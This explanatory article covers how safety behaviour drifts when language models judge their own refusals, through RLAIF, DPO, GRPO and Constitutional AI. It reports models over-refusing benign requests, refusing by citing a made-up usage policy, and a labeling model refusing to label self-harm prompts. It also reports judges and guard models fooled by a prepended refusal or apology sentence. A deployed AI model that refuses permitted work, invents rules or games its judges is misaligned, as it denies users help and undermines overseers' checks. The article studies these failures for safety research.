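# How safety behavior drifts when language models score their own refusals

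## What it means for a model to score its own refusals

Self-judged training uses a language model's own judgments of its replies, or those of a copy or closely related model, as the training signal. Developers use it to train for many qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy and style. For safety, the judgment is often whether it was better to refuse a request or to answer it.

A model trained only to predict text will comply with a request for burglary advice much as it does with a request for a recipe. Developers later train it to refuse by giving it feedback on which replies they prefer. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and training steers the model toward the ones they picked. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same procedure but uses a model to compare the replies. Researchers call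 this model the judge and the model being trained the policy.

The same network can be both judge and policy. A slight bias toward refusing or answering can then pass from the judge to the policy, and into the next round's verdicts if the updated policy becomes the judge. "Drift" means any change, intended or not, that builds up over such training in how often a model refuses or how easily jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals) succeed.

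### Why hand the judging to a model

The most obvious reason to have a model do the scoring is money. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated that a label from a model costs less than a tenth as much as a human one. On summaries of Reddit posts, the best model judge agreed with human raters 78% of the time, compared with 73–77% agreement between human raters. On harmlessness, the judge's agreement with humans was lower, about 72% at best. Human evaluators rated 88% of replies from the policy trained on AI feedback harmless, against 76% for a policy trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model. But a refusal is a harmless reply to nearly any request, so these rates cannot show whether the policy has begun refusing ordinary questions.

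A model judge also lets a developer change the rules on what to refuse more quickly, by rewriting the judge's instructions instead of collecting new human comparisons. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives this as one motive for AI feedback. It also reports that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and that the resulting assistant could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation once it met an objectionable question, so human feedback can distort refusals too. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) adds that human labels may cap the training signal at human level, and that a frozen scorer cannot improve along with the model it trains.

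A lab that has a model score its own refusals gives up an outside check. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers one reply with the probability that a model does. This raises the questions of how well the model's probability matches the person's and how its bias affects later learning.

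### One request through one round

An iteration is one full round of generating replies, judging them and updating the policy. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, give a good borderline request to follow through it: someone who runs a small shop asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. By the definition they adopt, a model should answer. (The replies and scores below are invented; the judging procedure is the one Lee and colleagues used.)

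The policy generates two replies, with some randomness so that they differ. One is a refusal to discuss theft. The other lists hidden pockets, swapped price tags and a partner who distracts the staff, and gives a tip for spotting each.

The judge then receives the request, the two replies numbered 1 and 2, and an instruction to pick the better one. Each reply's score is the probability the judge assigns to its number, the token "1" or "2". Judges, especially smaller ones, tend to favor one position, so Lee and colleagues run every comparison twice, once in each order, and average the scores. If the refusal gets 0.70 when it comes first and 0.42 when it comes second, its average is 0.56 and it narrowly wins.

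The result is a preference pair, two replies to one request with the refusal marked as preferred and the answer as rejected. Some methods train on the score of 0.56. Others record only which reply won, so a score of 0.56, which is close to chance, counts as much as one of 0.99.

Finally, the update adjusts the policy's weights to make the refusal more probable and the answer less probable. Because the policy uses the same weights for every request, the adjustment can also affect its responses to questions that resemble the shopkeeper's. One pair has very little effect, but thousands of pairs that similarly favor refusal can have a large effect over several iterations.

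### From the label to the weights

The older way to turn labels into updates uses a reward model, a network that takes a request and a reply and outputs one number. Developers usually build it from a copy of the language model and train it to give preferred replies higher numbers than rejected ones. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy toward high-scoring replies, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is typically the policy as it stood before this training. The penalty is there because the reward model learns from the early policy's replies and becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from them. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale".

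Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a policy can train on preference pairs directly, by minimizing this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

In this formula, $x$ is the request, $y_w$ the preferred reply and $y_l$ the rejected one. The policy gives a reply with probability $p$ and the reference model gives it with probability $q$, so $\Delta$ measures how much more or less likely training has made that reply. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\beta$ controls how close training keeps the policy to the reference model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs.

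At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both ratios equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. If training then makes the refusal 2.7 times as likely as it was and the answer 7.4 times less likely, the two logarithms move to about +1 and −2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the term inside $\sigma$ becomes 0.3 and the loss falls to 0.554.

Two properties of this loss matter for refusals. First, whether a request was dangerous affects the loss only through the judge's label, so swapping the labels on a pair would push the model toward answering instead of refusing. Second, Rafailov and colleagues show that a pair has a larger effect on the update the more the policy's own ranking disagrees with the label. This helps when the label is right, but it also gives extra weight to the judge's mistakes on requests that the policy had been handling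 well.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for mathematical reasoning. GRPO compares replies in groups instead of pairs. The policy generates several replies to one prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*), and a reward model or a judge scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes replies with positive results more likely and the rest less likely.

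Because of the division, a judge's slight preference can have as much effect as a strong one, as long as it is consistent enough to stand out from the noise in the scores. Suppose a judge scores four replies to the shopkeeper out of ten, giving the three refusals 8 each and the one answer 2. After normalizing, each refusal gets +0.58 and the answer gets −1.73. If a second judge barely prefers the refusals, giving them 6 each and the answer 5, the normalized values are the same.

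In the iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, the current policy becomes the new reference model at the start of each iteration. The penalty for diverging from the reference model therefore limits how far the policy moves within one iteration, but not how far it moves in total. Over several iterations, the model can become much more likely to refuse without any single iteration showing an unusual change.

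### Four arrangements that pass for "self" judging

The word "self" gets attached to at least four arrangements, and they differ in what holds still during training.

In the strictest form of self-scoring, the model being trained is also the judge. Yuan and colleagues use this setup: each model in their series scores its own replies, the resulting pairs train the next model, and that model scores the next batch. Both the replies and the standard for judging them can drift, because each new model can interpret the same judging instructions differently. If the first round makes the model refuse more, the second round's judge is a model that refuses more, and it may also score refusals higher. But refusing and judging refusals are different tasks, and only experiments can show whether they change together. The loop can also drift toward leniency.

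Using a frozen earlier copy as the judge looks much the same at first, because the judge and policy start with identical weights. Lee and colleagues ran this version on helpful dialogue, with the starting checkpoint scoring replies directly throughout training. The judge's standard stays fixed, but the policy can still shift toward whatever the checkpoint scores highest, including replies it scores highly by mistake. Any such flaw in the judge persists throughout training, and each sampled reply is another chance to trigger it.

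Often the judge is a related model, such as a larger one from the same family. In the main experiments of Lee and colleagues, the largest PaLM 2 model labeled replies for the smallest. The choice made sense because, on summaries, the large judge agreed with human raters 78.0% of the time and the smallest only 62.7%. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that mistakes overlap substantially more between models that share a developer or base architecture. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks, shows a small case of favoritism. GPT-5.6 Sol as judge ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, from its own family, second of nine models, while both other judges ranked Luna fourth. When the judge comes from the same family, the policy can drift toward the family's habits, and errors that the whole family makes go uncorrected.

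Using a separate model as the judge, from another developer and another base, is not self-judging, though it is sometimes called that because no human labels the data. The policy can adopt the judge's line between acceptable and unacceptable requests, or learn replies that exploit that particular judge. These runs are most useful as a comparison. If over-refusal rises just as fast under a separate judge, self-judging is probably not the cause.

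Papers do not always make clear which arrangement they used. A team may also collect verdicts from the current model once, fit a reward model to them, and then use that reward model, frozen, as the scorer in place of the current model.

### Three measures, none sufficient alone

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests, usually ones that resemble harmful ones. The attack success rate is the share of harmful or jailbreak prompts that get a harmful answer, so lower is safer. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) defines it for a given harmful behavior as the average score of the model's outputs on $N$ test prompts, where a classifier scores each output 1 if it shows the behavior and 0 if it does not.

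Five invented models show how each number misleads when it stands alone.

| Invented model | Refusal rate | Over-refusal | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Answers everything | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Refuses at alarming words | 98% | 45% | 60% |
| Offers safe advice instead of refusing | 40% | 3% | 5% |
| Weighs each request | 95% | 6% | 12% |

The model that refuses everything scores perfectly on attack success rate. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes such a model as completely harmless and completely useless. The model that answers everything gets the best score on over-refusal. The refusal rate ranks the word-matcher above the model that weighs each request, although a jailbreak that avoids alarming words gets past the word-matcher more often than not. It also underrates the model that offers safe advice, which seldom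 refuses and almost never does harm.

A change in one measure of a model's safety behavior is poor evidence about another, because models do not vary only from lax to strict. Cui and colleagues compared 32 models and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones, which looks like a trade-off. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, compared over-refusal with harmful output across 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03). One of their models, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench and still gave harmful replies to 11.7% of toxic ones. The two studies used different models and measured different things. Cui and colleagues counted refusals for both kinds of prompt, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas counted a reply to a toxic prompt as safe if it did no harm, even if it was not a refusal.

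Most experiments draw on a few benchmarks. One of them, HarmBench, contains 510 harmful behaviors, 400 in text and 110 involving images, and attack methods turn these behaviors into test prompts. Small choices in procedure make figures from different papers hard to compare. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of output an evaluator allows could shift attack success rates under earlier metrics by up to 30%.

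WildJailbreak, from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), draws on jailbreak tactics found in real chat logs. It has 262,000 prompts with replies, of four types: plain harmful requests, plain harmless requests that resemble them, harmful requests in jailbreak form, and harmless requests in jailbreak form. Its evaluation set has 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts but only 210 harmless ones, so each refusal of a harmless prompt raises a model's over-refusal rate by about half a percentage point.

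The standard small test for over-refusal is XSTest, which has 250 harmless questions, such as where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe counterparts. Röttger and colleagues separate full refusals from partial ones, where a reply declines and then answers anyway. In their tests, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%, so its refusal rate is either 38% or 59.6%, depending on whether partial refusals count. Cui and colleagues consider XSTest too easy now because Llama 3 70B answers nearly all of it. The test therefore has little room to show improvement, but it can still show a model getting worse.

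The replacement, OR-Bench, has 80,000 harmless prompts, a hard subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything. A model wrote the harmless prompts by rewriting harmful ones, and a prompt counted as harmless if a majority of three models (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) passed it. The team also tried Claude 3 Opus as a moderator but dropped it as overly conservative. The choice is defensible, and the three-model panel came close to human experts in accuracy. Still, using the panel means that the benchmark, like the training, relies on model judgments.

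### When two judges make the same mistake

A judge or classifier usually decides whether a test reply was a refusal or a harmful answer. If the same judge was used in training, the evaluation partly measures how well the policy has learned to score highly with that judge. Mazeika and colleagues found that several earlier papers evaluated their methods on the same metric those methods had optimized, and they call for held-out classifiers. But a held-out judge helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the training judge.

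Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the arithmetic. If two judges wrongly accept bad items at rates $a$ and $b$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share of bad items that both accept is

$$ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

If each judge misses 20% of unjustified refusals and their errors are independent, both judges miss the same 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, that share rises to 9.8%. Training makes this worse, because it favors replies that the training judge scores too generously. At that correlation, the evaluation judge misses about half of the unjustified refusals that get past the training judge (9.8 out of 20), compared with 20% of unjustified refusals overall.

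Choosing an evaluation judge from another family reduces shared mistakes only slightly. In the formula, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the rate of shared mistakes from 9.8% to 8.2%, while halving both models' error rates lowers it to 4.2%. Gorbett and colleagues also found little benefit when they measured 15 models. Pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but they jointly accepted nearly as many false claims (8.9% against 9.8%), and slightly more under a second way of reading the models' verdicts. Those were factual claims, not refusals, so the exact figures may not carry over. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' errors grow more alike as their capabilities rise, so finding a judge that makes different mistakes is likely to get harder.

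The problem has already shown up with refusals in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) saw models learn to refuse requests by citing a made-up usage policy. Stronger judges that had not scored the training replies also rated these refusals highly.

The choice of judge affects some of the three measures more than others. Al Hasan and Biswas had two judges from different model families label the same replies. Across models and benchmarks, the judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.99, but their harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.36. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two harmful-compliance rates were 0.11% and 1.12%. The judges disagreed mostly on replies that help a little or help after a disclaimer. A reported fall in attack success rate therefore depends much more on the choice of judge than a reported rise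 in over-refusal does.

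## How well models judge refusals, and how their errors build up

Models recognize plain refusals well, but they are much less reliable at deciding whether a reply is harmful or whether refusing was the right choice. A safety label depends on both judgments. Researchers have tested these abilities outside training by comparing models' verdicts with those of people or other models.

### Recognizing a refusal

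*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) tested models on translating and summarizing legal material. Three judges from different developers agreed almost perfectly on which replies were refusals, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance. They agreed less on whether a reply carried a disclaimer, with a kappa of 0.75 to 0.80. Refusals are easy to spot in such tasks because a model either produces the translation or does not. They are less clear-cut in open conversation. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) ran two refusal labelers on logs of real chats, and they agreed on 89% of first replies.

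Refusals that lack the usual wording are harder to catch. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), when asked a loaded question, models often declined to name a culprit because the question gave no evidence either way. The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, frequently failed to recognize these answers as refusals.

Models also mistake answers for refusals, including when they judge their own replies. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) found that unmodified SmolLM2, GLM-4 and Qwen3 models counted nearly all replies to harmful prompts as refusals, including some that the reference judge marked as answers. A training loop with such a judge would treat those harmful answers as successes and not correct them.

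*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) tested whether models can predict their own refusals. It measured their sensitivity with d′, a statistic that is 0 for guessing and grows as predictions improve. Overall d′ was 2.4 to 3.5, but it fell by 40–75% near the boundary between requests the models refuse and requests they answer. For a model that favors neither prediction, a d′ of 3 means about 93% of predictions are correct, and a 40–75% drop in d′ lowers that to 65–82%. Over-refusal happens mostly near that boundary, so models are worse at predicting their refusals on the requests where over-refusal is most likely.

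### Refusal wording as a shortcut

Guard models are classifiers that filter harmful requests to a chatbot and harmful replies from it, and they can also serve as judges. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that some guards treat refusal wording itself as a sign that a reply is safe.

The training data are a likely explanation. WildGuardMix, a widely used set, has 21,286 replies to harmful prompts. Half of them (10,651) are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". In a second set, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A guard can do well on such data by looking for refusal phrases, without learning to check the rest of the reply.

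To test this, Feng and colleagues took 282 harmful replies from a test set and added a short refusal sentence to the start of each. The rest of each reply was unchanged and still harmful, so the verdict should have stayed the same. The table gives the share of harmful replies for which at least one of three refusal sentences flipped the verdict to harmless. The last column gives the same figure for three control sentences, such as a remark about the capital of France.

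| Guard | Training data | Flipped by a refusal sentence | Flipped by a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Aegis2-derived | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard-7B caught only 67% of the harmful replies without the refusal sentences, so adding them reduced its catches by more than half. They had little effect on the two guards trained on Aegis2. That dataset includes 5,200 synthetic safe replies, many of which explain a danger or offer other help instead of simply refusing, so refusal phrases are a weaker clue to the label. The comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the guards also differ in other ways. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard,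 whose training data are not public, also used refusal phrases as a shortcut. Within a family, the smaller guard was usually more vulnerable.

Some guards report separately whether a reply is harmful and whether it is a refusal. When adding a refusal sentence made WildGuard-7B label a harmful reply harmless, its refusal label also changed 62% of the time. For Qwen3Guard-8B, the refusal label changed 19% of the time. A refusal sentence can therefore lower a guard's harm rating even when the guard still labels the reply as answering the request.

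General-purpose models have a similar weakness when they compare two replies, a task closer to preference labeling. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, gave 11 judges pairs of replies that were identical except for an apology at the start of one, so the correct verdict was a tie. On a scale where 100 means always, nine judges favored the reply with the apology by at least 39 points, and GPT-4 Turbo reached 97. Command R favored the reply without the apology by 49 points. The effect was much smaller in realistic comparisons between different models' replies, where adding apologies to one model's replies changed its win rate by at most 15 points. Panels of several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it. The judges were models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better.

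Because of this shortcut, a reply that apologizes and then complies would score well in training, so attack success could rise while the judge's measured refusal rate stayed high. On a harmless request, the same wording could decide a close comparison in favor of refusing, which would raise over-refusal.

### Judging harm in red-team outputs

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies that four open-weight models gave during red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its weak points. They then tested four specialized safety judges on a balanced subset, in which people had rated half the replies harmful and half harmless. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% on some replies from Llama 3.1 8B.

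Moving the cutoff between "harmful" and "harmless" did not help. On replies from the same model, the judge JailJudge scored a random harmful reply higher than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Agreement between judges also did not guarantee that they were right. One judge's accuracy dropped from 54% to 17% on replies that all the other judges had got wrong, roughly as expected if judges share errors.

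The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because people labeled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. Clear refusals, which judges usually get right, therefore rarely appear in the sample. By the paper's counts, people agreed with the flag on 1,437 of the 6,642 replies, or 22%.

Safety training also selects replies by a judge's verdict, but it favors those rated safe, while attackers look for those rated harmful. Human labelers never saw the harmful replies that StrongREJECT rated safe, so the experiment gives little evidence of how many there were.

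### Whether judges favor their own replies

A judge might score a reply higher because the judge wrote it. This is hard to measure, since a strong model's replies may deserve their higher scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's score for its own reply with a gold judgment of that reply, instead of with the judge's scores for other models' replies.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test by having ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list. When the sets were unlabeled, judges no longer favored their own and instead showed a small bias against them. Adding labels led judges to raise their scores for sets labeled as their own and lower them for sets labeled as another model's, whether or not the label was true.

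Safety judgments show a related bias. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rated an action as less risky when it appeared in their own earlier turn of a conversation than when a user presented the same action for review. The effect was strongest when the model had just produced the action. Stating that the model was the author had little effect. Chae and colleagues found otherwise, but the two teams used very different material. Showing the judge each reply in a fresh prompt, as Lee and colleagues did, avoids the setting where this bias is strongest.

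Self-preference does not in itself favor refusing, because in most self-judging loops the same policy wrote both replies. It could still matter indirectly. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work that traced self-preference to familiarity, with judges giving higher scores to text that is more predictable to them. Stock refusals are very predictable to a model that refuses often, so such a judge might reward whichever habit the model already has. None of these experiments tested that on refusals.

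### When a judge prefers an unnecessary refusal

In one example from training, a judge favored a refusal against its instructions. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, trained agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. GPT-4o judged the attempts in pairs, and each attempt earned one point for a win and half a point for a tie. Under the judge's instructions, agents should not refuse benign tasks, and the judge should prefer helpful completion in borderline cases.

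One benign task asked for a summary of recent research on sound-frequency therapy. The attempt that found and summarized a research file scored 2.5, the refusal scored 2, and two attempts that answered from general knowledge scored 1 and 0.5. Based on these scores alone, GRPO's normalization would give the refusal an advantage of +0.63 and the two general-knowledge answers −0.63 and −1.26, so the update would make refusing more likely.

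The ranking is understandable, because an agent that is asked for recent findings and answers from memory has done the job badly. The judge may have been penalizing those answers more than rewarding the refusal. Agarwal and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the judge's leftover caution, so it doesn't show how often such rankings occur.

In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) labeled 443 preference pairs in two ways. In one version, Llama 3.3 70B gave a verdict on each reply. In the other, the same model only answered narrow questions, such as whether the request asked for a specific method, and fixed rules turned its answers into a label. The two versions disagreed on 93 pairs, or 21%. Lyu and Rahmani also measured the effect on a trained model.

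Lyu and Rahmani then trained Gemma 4 12B on each set of labels with DPO, using five random seeds. The table shows its average refusal rates on OR-Bench.

| Labels used in training | Refusal of hard harmless prompts | Refusal of toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.2% | 86.1% |
| Judge's verdicts | 45.6% | 84.8% |
| Rules | 40.5% | 85.0% |

The judge's labels did not detectably raise over-refusal, but they also did not produce the reduction that the rule-based labels did. The two sets of labels led to no detectable difference in how often the model refused toxic prompts. Neither set is ground truth, and the pairs came from a selection built around the rule-based method, which may have favored that method.

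The labeling model sometimes refused to do the labeling. In a separate check on 200 prompts, it failed to classify eight, all of them among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, and replied with a refusal or a message of support instead. A pipeline that drops such failures would have fewer labels on self-harm, where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

### How a steady error becomes drift

A judge's random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but its systematic mistakes remain, and rerunning the judge will not expose them. Lyu and Rahmani cite work by Norman and colleagues (2026) in which two widely deployed judges gave consistent verdicts when rerun (reliability above 0.95) but still showed severe position bias.

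Developers can turn position bias into random noise by shuffling the order of the replies. Agarwal and colleagues did this because their judge picked whichever came first about 60% of the time. Shuffling doesn't reduce a bias toward refusal wording, because a reply's wording is the same wherever it appears.

How far a steady error can move the policy depends on the penalty for leaving the reference model. That penalty is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Consider one harmless request, and count every reply as either a refusal or an answer. The reference model refuses with probability $q$ and the policy with probability $p$. The judge scores refusals higher than answers by an average gap of $d$, and the penalty has strength $b$. Training then tries to maximize

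$$p\,d \;-\; b\left[\,p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\,\right].$$

The first term is the extra reward from refusing, and the second is the KL penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \;=\; \frac{q}{1-q}\; e^{d/b}.$$

The fraction on the left is the odds of refusal, so the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds by $e^{d/b}$. If the judge is neutral, $d$ is 0 and the odds stay the same. If the penalty $b$ is weak, even a small gap $d$ changes the odds a lot.

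Suppose a model refuses 20% of the time (odds of 0.25) and $d/b$ is 0.5. Each full optimization multiplies the odds by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. The effect over several rounds depends on whether developers update the reference model each round, as in iterative GRPO.

| Round | Over-refusal, reference renewed each round | Over-refusal, reference fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
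| 2 | 40% | 29% |
| 3 | 53% | 29% |

With a fixed reference, the second and third rounds change nothing because the policy is already at the best balance between reward and penalty. If the reference is renewed each round, the penalty restarts from zero, and over-refusal more than doubles between the first and third rounds even though the judge becomes no more biased.

The same arithmetic applies to a lenient judge. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and the judge favors answering them by the same amount, the model's refusal rate falls to 92%, then 87%, then 81% when the reference is renewed each round.

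The difference between 40.5% and 45.6% over-refusal in Lyu and Rahmani's experiment multiplies the odds by 1.23, which corresponds to a $d/b$ of about 0.2. A $d/b$ of 0.5 is a strong bias by comparison. But with a renewed reference, even a $d/b$ of 0.2 would take a model from 20% to 31% in three rounds.

### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the gap stays constant, that each round of training reaches the optimum, and that every harmless request starts with the same odds of refusal. Real training can violate all of these assumptions.

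The gap is likely to change when the judge changes. If the gap halves every round, over-refusal in the example levels off at about 40%, however long training continues. If it grows, a fixed reference no longer prevents drift. For example, raising $d/b$ from 0.5 to 1 would increase over-refusal from 29% to 40% even with the original reference. When the reward comes from a majority vote among the model's own replies, the gap depends directly on what the model already tends to do.

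Even with a fixed judge, the gap can shrink as the policy's replies become more alike. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' runs, the share of comparisons that ended in a tie rose from about 0.5 to 0.75, and a tie gives no signal about which reply to prefer. The gap can also reverse. Kireyev cites an analysis of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' replies. In that analysis, refusing on ethical grounds cut a model's win rate from 36% to 8%. A judge that copied those voters would push a policy toward answering harmful requests as well as harmless ones.

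Full optimization is the least realistic assumption. Agarwal and colleagues used a penalty strength of 0.001. At that strength, if refusals scored 0.01 points higher than answers, the formula would multiply the odds of refusal by about 22,000, raising a 20% refusal rate to nearly 100%. The changes they measured were far smaller and went in both directions. After training with the same judge, refusals of benign tasks rose from 13% to 23% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and fell from 43% to 19% for Phi-4. With a penalty this weak, the length of training and the size of each update probably limit drift much more than the penalty does. If so, a fixed reference model would give little protection.

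Drift can be much slower when refusal rates vary between requests. An over-refusal rate of 20% could mean that a model refuses each harmless request 20% of the time, or that it refuses a fifth of them 96% of the time and the rest 1% of the time. In the second case, the same three rounds with a renewed reference raise over-refusal to only 23%, compared with 53% in the first, because multiplying the odds has little effect on a probability already close to 0 or 1. A judge's bias therefore changes refusal rates most on requests where the model is undecided.

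Requests that the policy nearly always refuses pose a different problem, because GRPO learns only from the replies that the policy generates. If the policy refuses a request 97% of the time, 89% of groups of four replies will contain only refusals, leaving no answer for the judge to score above them. This slows any further rise in over-refusal, but it also makes existing over-refusal hard to undo, even after someone corrects the judge.

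## Constitutional AI and later tests of it

Constitutional AI is a method for training a model to decline harmful requests without using human labels of harm. Anthropic introduced it in December 2022, in what Lee and colleagues describe as the first work on RLAIF. Human feedback had left Anthropic with an assistant that met sensitive questions with canned refusals, and its researchers wanted one that would explain its objections. Apart from some worked examples, the only human guidance on harm was a set of short written principles, which they called a constitution. (The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2026 is a different document.)

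Constitutional AI has two stages. A model first rewrites its own harmful replies, and the rewritten versions become training examples. Then a model compares pairs of replies, and its choices supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

### Rewriting harmful replies

The rewriting starts with a helpful-only model. People had compared its replies for helpfulness but never for harm, so it complied with most requests. Bai and colleagues gave it 182,831 red-team prompts, conversations designed to draw out harmful replies. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of them, and a pretrained model generated the other 140,335.

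For each prompt, the model wrote a reply, critiqued it, and revised it. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. When instructed to identify anything harmful in its reply, the model writes that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal. It is then instructed to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and the revision advises against hacking. The model critiqued and revised its reply four times per prompt, each time using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16.

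The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later revisions added little. In a sample about stealing from a grocery store, the first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks, and the second critique calls this perfect. The fourth critique says that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, and the last revision leaves out that talk. The model has to write a critique whether or not the reply needs one, and under four of the 16 principles it has to give the strongest argument that the reply is harmful or could be better.

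Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with reward models trained on human comparisons. With each revision, the harmlessness score rose and the helpfulness score fell. Some loss of helpfulness is intended when the request is harmful, but giving less help would be a fault on a harmless request.

They then trained a fresh pretrained model on the revisions from all four steps. To keep it useful, they also trained it on two of the helpful-only model's replies to each of 135,296 ordinary prompts.

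### Comparing pairs of replies

The newly trained model then wrote two replies to each red-team prompt. A judge received the conversation, the replies as options A and B, and one of a second set of 16 principles. One principle was to choose the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The probabilities the judge assigned to A and B became the label.

This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. Bai and colleagues combined them with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness to train one reward model. They then used reinforcement learning to train the policy against that reward model, with the earlier prompts and nearly a million new model-generated ones. The main runs used models with 52 billion parameters.

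The human helpfulness labels are an important safeguard. *Toward Safer, More Helpful Models*, a summary of the experiment, points out that a reward for harmlessness alone might have taught the model to answer "I don't know" to everything.

### Who did the judging

Constitutional AI used a frozen model related to the policy as the judge, so the policy never judged its own replies during reinforcement learning. In the main run, the judge was a model pretrained only to predict text. In another run, it was the helpful-only model, which wrote out its reasoning before choosing. In both runs, the judge finished labeling before reinforcement learning began, and the reward model trained on those labels stayed fixed.

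The rewriting stage comes closer to self-judgment, because the helpful-only model criticized its own replies. Even there, a different model learned from the results.

The published curves show the model's scores at many points within single training runs. No new judging took place between those points, so the curves do not show successive rounds of self-judgment. Bai and colleagues left updating the reward model with fresh AI labels to future work. Their experiment can show how a policy drifts toward the preferences of a fixed reward model, but not how a policy and its judge change together.

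Before any training, "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" tested whether models could judge replies, using 438 pairs with known answers. Of these, 217 were written to be harder, including some in which an evasive reply should lose to a harmless and helpful one. Larger models were considerably more accurate when they wrote out their reasoning. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on human labels.

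### Helpfulness and harmlessness during training

To compare the trained models, crowdworkers held conversations in which two models each replied at every turn, and picked the better reply. Bai and colleagues collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 snapshots. They converted these into Elo ratings, a chess system in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. *Toward Safer, More Helpful Models* gives approximate ratings for three of the models.

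| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback on helpfulness only | 145 | −50 |
| Human feedback on helpfulness and harmlessness | 100 | 0 |
| Constitutional AI | 110 | 120 |

By the standard Elo formula, the constitutional model's 120-point lead over the model in the middle row means raters would judge its reply more harmless 67% of the time. They would judge its reply more helpful than the helpful-only model's 45% of the time. The version whose judge wrote out its reasoning was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

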